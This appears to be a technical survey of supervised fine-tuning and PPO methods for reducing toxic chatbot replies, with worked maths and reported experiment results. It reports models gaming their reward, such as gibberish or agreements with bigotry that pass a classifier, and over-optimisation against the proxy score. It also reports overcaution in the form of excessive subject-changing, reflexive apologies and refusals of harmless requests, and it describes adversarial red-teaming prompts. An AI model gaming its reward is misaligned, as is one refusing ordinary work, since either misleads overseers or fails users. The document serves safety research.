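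A "calm" style token lowered the flagged share even further, to 3.8%. But when people judged replies to adversarial conversations, they rated 60.0% of the calm model's replies safe, compared with 62.2% for the same kind of model without a style token. Calm wording evidently does little to change what a reply agrees with. Fine-tuning the full-size BlenderBot with safety tokens also helped little, lowering the flagged share from 10.0% to 8.0%.

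*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses a different form of this idea. It places an invented "quarantine" token throughout a body of training text and leaves that token out of the loss, so the model learns to respond to it but not to write it. This model and an otherwise identical one that did learn to write the token behaved equally well until they were fine-tuned on risky advice. After that, the model that hadn't learned to write the token was markedly safer. The researchers don't yet know why.

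### Bot-Adversarial Dialogue and "baked-in" safety

The replacement method received the most thorough early test, because Xu and colleagues compared it with an external filter and had people judge both. They first paid crowdworkers to chat with a chatbot for 14 turns while trying to provoke unsafe replies. The workers labeled each reply as they went, and other workers checked the labels. The resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, has 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and chatbots wrote a third of those. The researchers use "unsafe" and "toxic" interchangeably, but their category is wider than this report's definition and includes, for instance, a chatbot cheerfully approving of stealing from people in a park.

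The workers first tried swearing at the chatbot, which existing classifiers easily caught. New instructions suggested asking open questions about sensitive topics instead. These questions drew more unsafe replies, even though the workers' own messages became less offensive. Chatbots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages and to 12.9% of harmless ones. Workers also got unsafe replies more often late in a conversation, presumably because they had found that chatbot's weaknesses by then.

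In the training method they called "baked-in" safety, the researchers used a classifier to prepare the data, but the finished chatbot didn't need one. When the classifier flagged the last message or the reply, they replaced the reply with an offer to talk about a randomly chosen safe subject. They then trained the chatbot with the ordinary SFT loss and used a weight to control how often it saw the examples with replaced replies.

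The weight mattered. A small model trained from scratch on this data produced almost no flagged replies (0.05%), but it changed the subject so often that its replies to friendly conversations shared only half as many words with human replies as before. Fine-tuning on friendly conversations fixed this but raised the flagged share to 13.2%. The researchers got both a low flagged share (0.2%) and normal conversation only when they mixed many changes of subject into the friendly data. Deletion followed by fine-tuning on friendly conversations left the flagged share at 6.8%. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data can raise toxicity in a newer model too.

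The full-size BlenderBot, with 2.7 billion parameters, became safer mostly by changing the subject. At the lowest weight tested, it changed the subject in 0.2% of its replies to Reddit conversations, and the classifier flagged 7.5% of all replies. At the highest weight, it changed the subject in 66.1% of replies, and the classifier flagged 0.9%. Deleting every flagged example had removed only about 30% of the Reddit data, so the chatbot seems to have changed the subject roughly twice as often as the replacement rule would have. In friendly chats with people, though, it changed the subject in at most 0.5% of replies, so it had learned to tell the two kinds of conversation apart.

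The main safety test used 180 adversarial conversations, drawn from attacks on six chatbots so that no single chatbot's weaknesses dominated. *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021), the published version of the work, added 180 openly toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions. Three people judged each reply. To measure engagingness, crowdworkers read one conversation from each of two chatbots and chose which chatbot they would rather talk to for a long time.

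| Chatbot | Safe replies, adversarial conversations | Safe replies, openly toxic comments | Preferred to plain BlenderBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 59.4% | 54.4% | 23% |
| DialoGPT | 52.8% | 68.3% | 24% |
| BlenderBot, no safety measures | 55.0% | 67.8% | – |
| BlenderBot, baked-in safety | 78.3% | 100% | 49% |
| BlenderBot, same classifier as a filter | 83.9% | 97.8% | 51% |
| BlenderBot, filter trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | 94.4% | 97.8% | 47% |

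Baked-in safety cut unsafe replies to adversarial conversations by about half, from 45% to 21.7%. Using the same classifier as a filter instead did somewhat better, but the difference was only ten replies out of 180 and could be chance. With another classifier, the filter led by 21 replies (87.2% safe against 75.6%), which is less likely to be chance. A filter can still block an unsafe reply after the chatbot drafts it, while baked-in safety doesn't include that check.

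The better filter reached 94.4% because it was trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue itself, and adding a second classifier for sensitive topics such as politics and religion raised the figure to 96.6%. The 94.4% system let through some unsafe replies that contained no obviously bad words. For example, when asked about its least favourite country, the chatbot said that it lived in the United States and hated it there.

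The baked-in chatbot gave no unsafe replies to 180 openly toxic comments. With a sample this small, its true rate could be as high as about 1.7%, but that is still far below plain BlenderBot's rate of nearly a third. The classifier that labelled the training data was good at spotting open abuse, and the chatbot learned to spot it too. Both did worse on leading questions.

None of the three safer versions of BlenderBot in the table differed significantly from the original in engagingness. Another version, trained to give one bland apology, was significantly less engaging, losing to the original by 40% to 60%. Unlike the apology, an offer to discuss something else gave the user something to talk about. But the conversations in this test were friendly, and the baked-in chatbot almost never changed the subject in them. The results therefore don't show how people feel about a chatbot that responds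 to "Women belong in the home" by changing the subject.

### Replies that object

Researchers next tried to get chatbots to give a proper answer instead of changing the subject. *SaFeRDialogues* (Ung, Xu and Boureau, 2021) dealt with how a chatbot responds when a user complains about something unsafe it has said. The researchers took unsafe moments from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, had one group of crowdworkers write objections and another write gracious answers to them, and kept 7,881 conversations. After training on these, BlenderBot apologized in about 90% of its answers to such complaints, up from 19.2%. Raters judged its answers more likely than the original model's to lead to a civil conversation, by 83% to 17%, and found them no less engaging.

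The fine-tuned chatbot also shows how SFT can teach a shortcut. In an early version, the friendly examples included short descriptions of the speakers and the complaint examples did not, so the model learned to associate a missing description with apologizing. A quarter of its replies in ordinary conversation contained the word "sorry", and only 40% of those suited the context. Removing the descriptions largely solved this, but the final version could still apologize when it shouldn't. When it mentioned that American women couldn't vote until 1920 and the user called that sexist, it apologized as though the user had accused it. Its five most common replies, all apologies, made up 85% of its answers to complaints. The training also didn't prevent the original unsafe reply, so the chatbot could say it would reflect on a remark and then repeat it.

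*ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022) addresses the earlier point, when the user says something objectionable. It contains 58,137 conversations in which GPT-3 played the person with the objectionable views, so crowdworkers didn't have to write them. For each reply, a worker chose or wrote a rule of thumb, such as "It's wrong to think people of color are inferior", and then wrote an answer based on it. The instructions, which drew on research into persuasion, told workers to ask a question before confronting the person, show some empathy, and suggest a better course instead of only criticizing. Three other workers checked each conversation for rude or accusing answers.

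The researchers used this data to train a chatbot called Prost, starting from the same Reddit-trained model as BlenderBot. One version wrote only a reply, and the other wrote a rule of thumb before the reply. They tested both on real offensive Reddit posts from Baheti and colleagues' collection and used classifiers to label the replies.

| Chatbot | Agreed with the post | Disagreed | Labelled offensive |
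|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot | 24.2% | 14.0% | 19.6% |
| Instruct GPT-3 | 6.7% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| Prost, reply only | 7.3% | 14.8% | 6.0% |
| Prost, rule first | 4.6% | 38.7% | 19.3% |

The version of Prost that wrote a rule first did no better than BlenderBot in the last column, but it agreed with far fewer of the posts and objected to far more. Kim and colleagues think the classifier often wrongly labelled objections as offensive, because a sentence such as "It's not right to think gays are animals" repeats the insult to reject it. Instruct GPT-3, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, had the lowest offence rate. A developer who chose between these systems by toxicity score would therefore pick it, even though 90% of its replies took no side and it almost never objected.

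The researchers warn that a chatbot trained only on this data may object too much and become too negative, so they mixed in six collections of friendlier conversation. Almost all the crowdworkers lived in the United States, and most were white and liberal-leaning, so the rules of thumb reflect that group's idea of good manners.

### Learning from toxic replies as well

Ordinary SFT treats every reply in its data as something to copy. Khalatbari, Bang and colleagues (2023), in *Learn What NOT to Learn*, added a way to learn from the bad ones. Their method, LOT, first fine-tunes one language model on toxic replies and another on safe replies, then freezes both. As the chatbot trains, all three models produce probabilities for the next token, and the loss is

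ξ × SFT loss − γ × JS(chatbot, toxic model) + λ × JS(chatbot, safe model)

JS stands for Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. With logarithms in base 2, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The developer sets the weights ξ, γ and λ. The minus sign makes the loss fall as the chatbot moves away from the toxic model.

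Suppose a reply begins "My neighbours are" and the only possible next tokens are "lazy" and "kind". The toxic model gives "lazy" a probability of 90%, the safe model gives it 10%, and the chatbot gives it 50%. The chatbot's divergence from each model is then 0.147, so the two new terms cancel out if they have equal weights. If the chatbot lowers the probability of "lazy" to 20%, its divergence from the toxic model rises to 0.397 and its divergence from the safe model falls to 0.014. With γ and λ both set to 1, the two terms then reduce the loss by 0.38.

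Khalatbari and colleagues tested LOT on a small version of BlenderBot, using single message-reply pairs from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. The original chatbot had a toxicity score of 3.13 (the paper doesn't state the unit). SFT on all the replies, including toxic ones, lowered it only to 2.83. SFT on the safe replies alone lowered it to 1.16, and LOT lowered it to 0.61. LOT needed both of its new terms to do better than SFT on safe replies, because with only one of them the score was 1.27 or 1.23.

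Fluency also improved by the researchers' measure, though SFT on safe replies produced most of the same gain. Variety in word choice fell, partly because the chatbot stopped using stock sentences, which had made up about 10% of the original's output. Human raters judged LOT more than three times as safe as the model trained on all the replies. They did not compare it with the model trained only on safe replies, which had come closest to LOT on the automatic score, so the human results probably overstate LOT's advantage.

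Like ordinary SFT, LOT trains on fixed conversations. The toxic model represents toxic replies in general and doesn't show which ones the chatbot being trained tends to write.

### Recent data for safer replies

By 2026, much of the research on SFT for safety dealt with refusals of harmful requests, and toxic replies were only one concern among many. Some of its lessons also apply to toxic replies. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that a model often responds safely to about 95% of toxic prompts when refusals make up only about 5% of the examples. Adding more refusals often makes the model refuse harmless requests, as *Beyond Refusal Patterns* notes. In BlenderBot, the weight on changes of subject controlled the same trade-off.

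*Every Sample Counts* (2026) tries to avoid the trade-off by giving the model separate targets, so that a refusal becomes likely on unsafe prompts and unlikely on every safe one. In early experiments with a smaller dataset, the learned behaviour did not carry over to new prompts, and the researchers moved to 330,000 labelled examples.

Other projects focus on the replies used for training. *PsychoSafe* (2026) uses 7,019 training pairs with refusals that people wrote using ideas from psychology. One refusal tells the user that reaching out already means a lot, which is closer to *ProsocialDialog* than to a stock apology. *STAR-S* has the model write its own answers, and a moderation model discards those that comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. SFT on the remaining answers produces a better model, and the cycle repeats. This is close to RL because the model trains on its own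 writing, but *STAR-S* discards the failures, whereas RL would train the model to make them less likely.

### When a second stage is worth its cost

SFT is simple and usually takes less computing power than RL, so a developer needs a reason to add RL. One possible reason is that RL generalizes better, but researchers disagree about whether it does. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) quotes an earlier study's summary, "SFT memorizes while RL generalizes", though that study also found SFT indispensable as a first step. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) counters that plain SFT can match or beat RL on new problems if the data is suitable.

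Suitable data is hard to recognize in advance. *Beyond SFT* (2025) studied models that reason at length before answering. It found that one safety dataset helped while two others did little or made matters worse, and that improving safety often weakened the models' reasoning. There is less evidence on toxic replies. In a study of a BlenderBot model with 90 million weights, SFT alone had only a small effect.

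A developer can learn more from testing the chatbot after SFT than from this debate. One sign that more SFT will help little is that further safety training mainly produces evasive replies. When Xu and colleagues raised the weight on changes of subject from 1.0 to 1.5, the share of flagged replies fell by 1.2 percentage points, but the chatbot changed the subject in another 17% of its replies. Another sign is that new examples prevent toxic replies to the prompts they were written for but don't lower the toxic-reply rate on new adversarial prompts.

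The most useful check before adding RL is to sample several replies to each new prompt. If good replies regularly appear alongside toxic or evasive ones, the model can already write good replies but doesn't do so reliably. RL can compare those replies with each other, which SFT can't do, so the second stage is probably worth adding. If good replies almost never appear, RL has little to reinforce, and the money is better spent on more examples.

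## Reinforcement learning against a toxicity classifier

The simplest reward for RL is a toxicity classifier's score. People don't have to write good replies, as they do for SFT, or pick the better of two replies, as they do to train a reward model. However, the policy also learns from the classifier's mistakes.

### One PPO update

The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. In PPO, the policy generates a batch of replies, and the training program uses that batch to adjust the policy's weights several times. The updated policy then generates a new batch, and the cycle repeats.

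In one round, for example, the prompt might be "You're as lazy as my foreign neighbours, you useless bot." The policy generates the reply "Sorry, I got that wrong. Being foreign doesn't make anyone lazy, though." The classifier labels this reply clean, so the reward is +1. A toxic reply would get −1.

Next, the program subtracts the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. It divides the reply's probability under the policy by its probability under the frozen reference model, takes the natural logarithm of that ratio, and multiplies the result by β. If the reply is twice as likely under the policy, the logarithm is 0.69. With β set to 0.1, the penalty is 0.07 and the reward falls to 0.93. The average of this logarithm over many of the policy's replies approximates the KL divergence between the two models.

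The program then estimates the advantage, which is the reward minus the expected reward for this prompt. A second network, the value function, usually predicts the expected reward. If it predicts 0.5, the good reply has an advantage of 0.43, and a toxic reply to the same prompt would have an advantage of about −1.5. The update therefore depends on how each reply compares with the average for its prompt, not on how easy the prompt was.

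Finally, the program changes the weights to increase this quantity, averaged over the tokens in the batch:

min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

A is the advantage. The ratio is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the reply, and the clip function moves any ratio outside the range to the nearest end of it. If ε is 0.2 and "Sorry" had a probability of 10%, raising it to 12% increases the quantity, but raising it further adds nothing. For a token in the toxic reply, lowering the probability by more than a fifth adds nothing. If other examples in the batch lower the probability of "Sorry" to 5%, clipping doesn't reduce the incentive to raise it again.

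Clipping limits how far the policy can move from where it was at the start of each round, but not how far it can move over many rounds. With clipping alone, a token whose probability rose by 20% a round could go from 0.1% to over 50% in 35 rounds. The KL penalty limits this total change by comparing the policy with the reference model.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robots, with scores scaled so that random behaviour got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. Toxicity training doesn't require clipping, however. *RL-IF* (2026), a study of how training examples influence RL, uses a fixed KL penalty instead. In each round, its program goes through 64 replies four times in groups of eight, making 32 updates.

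### The best possible policy

Over all prompts, training tries to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(policy ‖ reference)

Here x is the prompt, y is a reply, r is the reward before the penalty, and E means the average over the policy's replies. If the policy could take on any probabilities at all, this problem would have an exact solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines, by setting the derivative with respect to each reply's probability to zero while requiring the probabilities to add up to one. The result is

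policy(y | x) = reference(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Ideal training thus multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, then rescales. The solution is unique, and physicists know its form as the Boltzmann distribution, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes.

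With rewards of +1 and −1, the odds of a toxic reply shrink by a factor of exp(2/β), which is 7.4 at β = 1 and 55 at β = 0.5. For example, a prompt that draws toxic replies 24% of the time has odds of 0.24/0.76, or 0.316. At β = 1, the odds fall to 0.043, a toxic rate of 4.1%. The table gives the same calculation for other prompts.

| Toxic rate under the reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
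|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3% | 0.04% | under 0.001% |
| 24% | 4.1% | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 55% | 14% | 0.3% |

Even with perfect training at β = 1, the chatbot gives toxic replies to the worst prompt more than half the time. The average toxicity rate over many prompts could still be very low if only a few prompts are this bad.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) suggests first choosing a target share of acceptable replies, then calculating β from that target and the reference model's current share. To reach a toxic rate of 1% with these rewards, the 24% prompt needs a β of 0.58 and the 90% prompt needs 0.29. No single β gives both prompts the same toxic rate. This is another reason to do SFT first, since it can lower the toxic rate on the worst prompts before RL begins.

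### Where the variety goes

Chatbots often become repetitive after RL, but the formula doesn't predict this. Replies with equal rewards keep their relative odds because ideal training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Suppose the reference model answers the hostile message with something toxic 24% of the time, "I don't know what you mean" 57% and the better reply 19%. At β = 1, the ideal policy gives these 4.1%, 71.9% and 24.0%. The evasive reply remains three times as common as the better one. Ideal training with this reward would therefore not make the chatbot repeat one safe phrase, but it would not correct its existing evasiveness either.

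Loss of variety must therefore come from imperfect optimisation or from errors in the reward. On optimisation, Dymetman points out that a real network can't represent every distribution. It is much easier for a network to learn one acceptable reply than to keep thousands in the right proportions. When β is small, a policy that produces acceptable replies slightly more often scores higher than one that is much more varied.

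Dymetman shows this with a tiny model that generates sequences of three symbols. A sequence is valid if its first and last symbols match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. By design, the model cannot use the first symbol when generating the last. With a reward of 1 for valid sequences and 0 for others, three sequences made up 97% of the trained model's output at β = 0.2, and a single sequence made up 97% at β = 0.1. Other settings of the same model came much closer to the ideal spread, but training did not reach them. This example gives reason to expect the same effect in large language models but does not prove it.

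*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the objective itself, maximising average reward, pushes the model towards a few outcomes, and that the KL penalty only counteracts this push and needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's probability, so that already common outcomes gain less.

Training against a classifier can increase the toxic replies that the classifier misses. Suppose the 24% of replies that are toxic include 4 percentage points of agreements, such as "Ha, so true", that the classifier passes as clean. At β = 1, the toxic replies it catches fall from 20% to 3.3%, but the agreements rise from 4% to 4.8%. Lowering β further removes the rest of the caught replies and raises the agreements to 5%, so training against this classifier cannot reduce the toxic rate below 5%.

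### Choosing the reward, the prompts and β

A binary reward treats all clean replies alike. A graded reward, such as 1 minus the toxicity score, carries more information because it rewards the policy for moving from very toxic to mildly toxic replies. But it also ranks the clean replies, and may rank them badly. If the evasive reply has a toxicity score of 0.01 and the better one has 0.20, their rewards differ by 0.19. A binary reward would leave the odds of the evasive reply over the better one at 3:1, while the graded reward would raise them to 3.6:1 at β = 1 and 20:1 at β = 0.1.

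The scale of a graded reward matters too. Hugging Face's tutorial *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO* tried three versions of the classifier's output as the reward. These were the probability of "neutral", the logarithm of the toxicity score, and the raw output before conversion to a probability. Training was smoothest with the raw output, likely because probabilities flatten out near 1. Going from 99% to 99.9% neutral adds only 0.009 to the probability but 2.3 to the log-odds, which the raw output roughly follows. With the raw output, the policy can keep earning reward by making clean replies look even cleaner, which isn't obviously desirable.

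Developers can also add other scores to the reward. *Text Detoxification* (2025) trains a model to rewrite toxic sentences, and its reward combines a non-toxicity score with a score for preserving the meaning. A chatbot has no original sentence to preserve, so its developer would need a different second score, such as one for whether the reply answers the user's message.

Most developers reward each reply separately. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2020) instead added the discounted rewards of later replies in the conversation to each reply's own reward. Suppose three successive replies get rewards of −0.1, −0.1 and −0.9, and the discount is 0.9 per turn. The first reply's total is then −0.1 − 0.09 − 0.73 = −0.92, although the reply was almost harmless. This method can teach a chatbot not to start quarrels, but it also penalizes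 replies for later toxicity they didn't cause, so the policy needs more conversations to learn the same thing.

Reinforcement learning can only discourage toxic replies that the chatbot produces during training, so some of the prompts have to draw them. If 2% of replies are toxic, a batch of 64 contains one or two toxic replies, while at 24% it contains about 15. Hugging Face therefore kept only the prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that scored above 0.3 for toxicity. But if all the prompts are hostile, only the KL penalty limits changes to the chatbot's behaviour in friendly conversation. A sensible mix includes ordinary messages, harmless messages about groups whose mention classifiers too often flag as toxic, and harmless-looking messages that tend to draw toxic replies.

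The policy's sampling method limits which faults training can correct. Many developers use top-p sampling, which chooses each token from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 90%. If a slur always falls outside that set, the policy never writes it during training and is never penalized for it. The slur may then appear in a deployed chatbot that samples from the full distribution.

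The program can sample several replies to each prompt and use their average reward as the expectation, so it doesn't need a value function. GRPO, a popular variant of PPO, works this way. If six of eight replies are clean, the average is 0.5, so clean replies have an advantage of 0.5 and toxic ones −1.5 (GRPO also rescales these numbers). If all eight are clean, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal. At a toxic rate of 2%, this happens with 85% of prompts.

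β has no meaning apart from the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. A value that worked with rewards of ±1 may be far too weak for raw classifier outputs that run from −5 to 5. Some developers avoid choosing it directly. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, set a target for the KL divergence and let the program adjust β by up to 1% per update, upwards when the policy was too far from the reference model and downwards when it was too close.

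### Over-optimisation

A classifier's score is a proxy for human judgement, and optimizing too hard for that score can produce replies that people judge to be worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in general instruction-following in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then used PPO to train a policy against a smaller model while tracking the large model's score, which they called the gold score.

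The smaller model's score kept climbing. The gold score climbed at first, peaked and then fell. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

gold score = d × (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the smaller reward model. With invented values of a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the gold score peaks at 0.74 when the divergence is about 55 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural ones). By about 400 nats, the whole improvement has gone.

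Random errors in the reward would slow the gold score's rise but not make it fall. If errors vary as much as real quality does, about half of a high-scoring reply's apparent advantage is luck, and the gold score rises half as fast as the proxy. For the gold score to fall, the policy must learn to produce kinds of text that the reward model systematically overrates. Toxicity classifiers overrate many kinds of text, from replies that agree with bigotry to gibberish.

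Larger reward models and more training data improved the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Larger policies gained less from training than smaller ones but did not over-optimise more, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with the KL penalty as without it. The penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, which halting the run would also have done. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings. Still, it suggests that developers shouldn't rely on the penalty to prevent the policy from exploiting the classifier. They need to score replies with human labels or an unrelated classifier during training, and stop when those scores stop improving.

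*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for this curve also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the safe divergence as a function of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, so a developer with little data should allow less divergence.

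### The main experiments from 2019 to 2023

Saleh and colleagues believed they were the first to use RL against toxicity in an open-domain chatbot. They began with a small chatbot trained on 109,000 casual Reddit conversations. One part produced a list of numbers that represented the whole reply, and another turned the list into words. Their hierarchical method adjusted both parts, while ordinary RL adjusted only the choice of words, and neither version used PPO.

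During training, the chatbot talked to a frozen copy of itself for three turns each, because longer conversations tended to become incoherent. The penalty was the toxicity probability from a simple classifier trained on 160,000 online comments. The original chatbot used swear words in 1.5% of its replies to 10,000 test messages, and RL cut this rate by more than two thirds. Word-level RL lowered the toxicity score as much as the hierarchical method did, probably because toxicity depends heavily on word choice.

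Non-toxic replies didn't always make sense. When a user typed "you're an idiot", the chatbot trained against the toxicity classifier answered that it was in its sunroom a lot. The frozen copy had also learned from casual conversation, so the chatbot probably saw few abusive messages during reinforcement learning.

A hundred crowdworkers then chatted live with the chatbots and rated each one from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity and how well it responded to what they said. The original chatbot's ratings totalled 14.27 out of 28. Training on five rewards at once gave 14.49 with the hierarchical method and 13.84 with word-level RL. These gaps are small, the crowdworkers didn't rate toxicity, and toxicity made up only 5% of the combined reward, so we can learn little from this comparison about how toxicity training affects a conversation. In a separate round with one reward per chatbot,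 the toxicity-trained versions scored 12.82 and 11.98. A word-level chatbot rewarded for asking questions had the lowest total, 9.80, and had learned to ask the same question repeatedly.

Faal and colleagues tried to keep classifiers' bias against mentions of minorities out of the reward. They trained a classifier on 1.8 million comments to detect toxicity and to identify its type and any gender, religion, race or sexual orientation mentioned. The extra tasks raised its precision (the share of its flags that were right) from 83% to 89%, and its recall (the share of toxic comments it caught) from 71% to 90%.

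They used this classifier as the reward in PPO on the smallest GPT-2, which continues text and is not a chatbot. On toxic prompts, the chance that at least one of 20 continuations was toxic fell from 70% to 4%. On non-toxic prompts, it fell from 23% to 0.5%. Further training on non-toxic text, which is close to SFT, lowered the figure for toxic prompts only to 45%. PPO also lowered the chance from 45% to 1.8% for prompts about African Americans, and from 37% to 3.4% for prompts about Asian Americans.

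These are the largest reductions in the early work, but the test favoured them because Jigsaw, which developed the Perspective tool used for scoring, had also published the comments that trained the reward classifier. The researchers also didn't run PPO with an ordinary classifier for comparison, so it isn't clear how much the correction for bias helped the language model. Perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model, stayed close to the original for most groups but rose from 71 to 95 on prompts about religion.

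Without the KL penalty, the model produced strings such as "cour cour cour cour", which contain nothing toxic for the classifier to penalize. With the penalty, the sentences were mostly readable, but the target divergence was high, at 18 nats. By Dymetman's formulas, removing every toxic reply takes only 0.27 nats for a prompt with a 24% toxic rate and 2.3 nats for one with a 90% rate. If the policy's divergence came close to the target, most of the change in its output was unrelated to removing toxic text.

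Hugging Face's tutorial made this kind of training easy to copy. It trained three open models on prompts of 10 to 15 tokens, then tested them on 400 toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions. The table gives the mean toxicity score of the models' continuations.

| Model | Before PPO | After PPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 125 million weights | 0.163 | 0.115 | −29% |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 0.188 | 0.092 | −51% |
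| GPT-J, 6 billion | 0.170 | 0.151 | −11% |

Scores varied so much from one comment to the next that the change in GPT-J could easily be due to chance. The developers had frozen some of the model's layers to fit it on one graphics processor, which may have limited how much it learned. They also found the larger models collapsed easily when the learning rate was too high.

The scores are open to doubt. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026), which follows the tutorial's set-up, identifies the evaluation classifier as a hate-speech detector from DaNLP, a toolkit for Danish. A detector built for Danish may not score English reliably.

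In *Let the Models Respond* (2023), Scalena, Sarti and colleagues compared SFT with RL on two chatbots, RedPajama with 3 billion weights and Falcon with 7 billion. SFT used conversations in which one side answers hate speech with reasoned objections. RL used the same hate-speech classifier as Hugging Face's tutorial. They tested on 5,549 prompts that Perspective scored at 0.5 or higher.

| Chatbot | Toxic replies before | After SFT | After RL |
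|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama 3B | 13% | 9% | 10% |
| Falcon 7B | 10% | 8% | 8% |

On a narrower set, where the original continuation was also toxic, SFT led by 13% to 16% for RedPajama and by 11% to 13% for Falcon. SFT therefore did at least as well as RL, but both methods reduced toxicity only modestly. The researchers applied the two methods separately, so the experiment doesn't show what RL adds after SFT.

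SFT and RL differed more in the replies they produced than in their toxicity rates. Given a racist remark about black people's looks, Falcon after SFT called the statement offensive and explained why. After RL, it said that "we are all brothers and sisters" and that an ugly nose doesn't matter much, which accepts part of the insult. The researchers also estimated how much each word of the prompt influenced the reply. SFT spread the influence more evenly across the prompt, while RL left the original pattern almost unchanged. RL may have changed the model's wording without changing how it processed the prompt, but results from two models are weak evidence for this.

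### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent researchers often test new training methods on the Hugging Face task, but seldom with current chatbots. An experiment on a BlenderBot with 90 million weights is closer to real conversation. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) looked for the training records that do the most harm in PPO. In simple games, these mostly had badly wrong advantage estimates, often with the wrong sign, so the program rewarded poor moves. Because the policy generates its own training data, one bad update can also spoil the next batch. Removing harmful records before each update sped up learning and improved the final result in games and in language-model training.

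A mildly rude reply might wrongly get a positive advantage because the value function predicted a lower reward. Reading a sample of the replies with the highest advantages would catch some of these errors with little effort.

A classifier can also supply labels instead of a reward. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) used a classifier to mark the less toxic of two replies, then trained on the pairs with DPO, which lowered the toxicity rate from 23% to 11%. The study also tried labelling with probes instead, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. This lowered the rate only to 14–15%, but new probes could still detect toxicity afterwards, which would help developers monitor it.

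Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) note in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that standard RL directly lowers the probability of a bad reply only when the policy generates it. As training makes toxic replies rarer, there are fewer chances to directly reduce the probability of those that remain. At a toxic rate of 0.1%, only about one in 16 batches of 64 replies contains a toxic reply.

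The researchers compared PPO, a simpler RL method and their own method, RePULSe, on a small language model. They used the prompt "This man is a" and continuations of at most two tokens, which let them calculate the exact probability of a bad continuation. PPO and the simpler method both cut this probability quickly and then made little further progress. RePULSe, which trains a second model to find low-reward continuations and then lowers their probability in the policy, kept reducing it to a much lower level.

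All the methods earned almost the same average reward, so a developer watching only the reward curve would have seen no difference between them. RePULSe takes roughly twice the computation per update, but it did better even when every method had the same number of samples. For a service with millions of conversations a day, the extra computation could be worthwhile, because toxic replies too rare to show up in a training batch would still occur every day.

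## One complete training run on BlenderBot

In 2024, Villate-Castillo and colleagues trained one chatbot with SFT and then PPO, measuring it along the way. They used the smallest version of the original BlenderBot, which has 90 million weights. It was old by then and tiny next to any commercial chatbot, but its size made RL practical. They report that toxic replies fell from 24% to 5% with no loss of coherence or grammar, but their evidence that the chatbot improved is much weaker than those figures suggest.

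### The fine-tuned starting point

SFT was meant to make the chatbot's replies to toxic messages less toxic and less generic. The researchers name two datasets, *ProsocialDialog* and Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, but it isn't certain that they used the second. Their citation for it leads to a paper on long conversations, and their conclusion instead cites a paper on training assistants with AI feedback.

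They also don't say whether they removed the toxic replies from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue before training on it. This could matter a lot, since Khalatbari and colleagues found that SFT on all of that dataset's replies barely helped, while SFT on only the safe ones helped considerably.

### A reward from three classifiers

A toxic reply gets a reward of −1 and any other reply gets +1. Three classifiers together determine whether a reply is toxic. Perspective is meant to detect explicit toxicity, and ToxiGen HateBERT, a Microsoft model, is meant to detect implicit toxicity. The researchers trained the third, ToxDialogDefender, to classify a reply in the context of its conversation.

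They tested the two existing classifiers on three sets of text. Perspective classified 91% of Jigsaw's comments correctly but only 62% of the statements in ToxiGen, a collection that focuses on implicit hate. ToxiGen HateBERT scored 82% and 87%. On a set from the company Surge AI, which had no connection with either classifier, they scored 82% and 80%. Because the two had different strengths, the researchers combined them with a logistic regression:

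log(P / (1 − P)) = −0.99 + 5.46 × Perspective + 1.09 × toxic − 2.08 × non-toxic

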